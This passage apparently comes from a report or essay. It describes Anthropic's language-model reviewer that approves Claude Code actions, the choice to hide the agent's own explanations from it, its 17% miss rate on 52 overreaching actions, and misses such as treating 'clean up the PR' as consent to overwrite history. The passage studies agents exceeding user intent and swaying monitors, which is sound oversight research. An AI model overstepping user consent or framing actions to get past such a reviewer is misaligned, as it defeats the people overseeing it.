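Anthropic designed an automatic reviewer, a language model that decides whether Claude Code may carry out an action. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes everything the agent writes about its actions, including its descriptions of the calls, so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision.

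Anthropic also tried leaving the agent's messages and the tools' results in the record, and the reviewer did worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic thinks the shorter record, without them, is easier to read and gives the agent's own framing less influence on the decision. The test set contained only 52 such actions, and the reviewer was a language model, not a person. This is still the closest thing to a direct test of whether an agent's explanations help whoever has to approve its actions, and the explanations did not help in this case.

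When the user's messages were also removed, the reviewer missed even fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that the user had plainly asked for. The most useful combination was the user's own words and exact facts about the action, which fits the results of Hossain and colleagues. This suggests that software should fill in the template's fields for the action, target and, where possible, effects, and that the user's instruction should appear beside them. The agent would then write only what software can't compute, with a label showing where the entry came from.

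Even then, someone would have to judge whether the user had agreed to the action, because no field that the agent or the software fills in can settle that. The finished reviewer missed 17% of the 52 actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had already agreed, for instance by reading "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. A manager who sees that the agent proposes to delete nine signed contracts can tell at once whether "tidy the folder" covered that.
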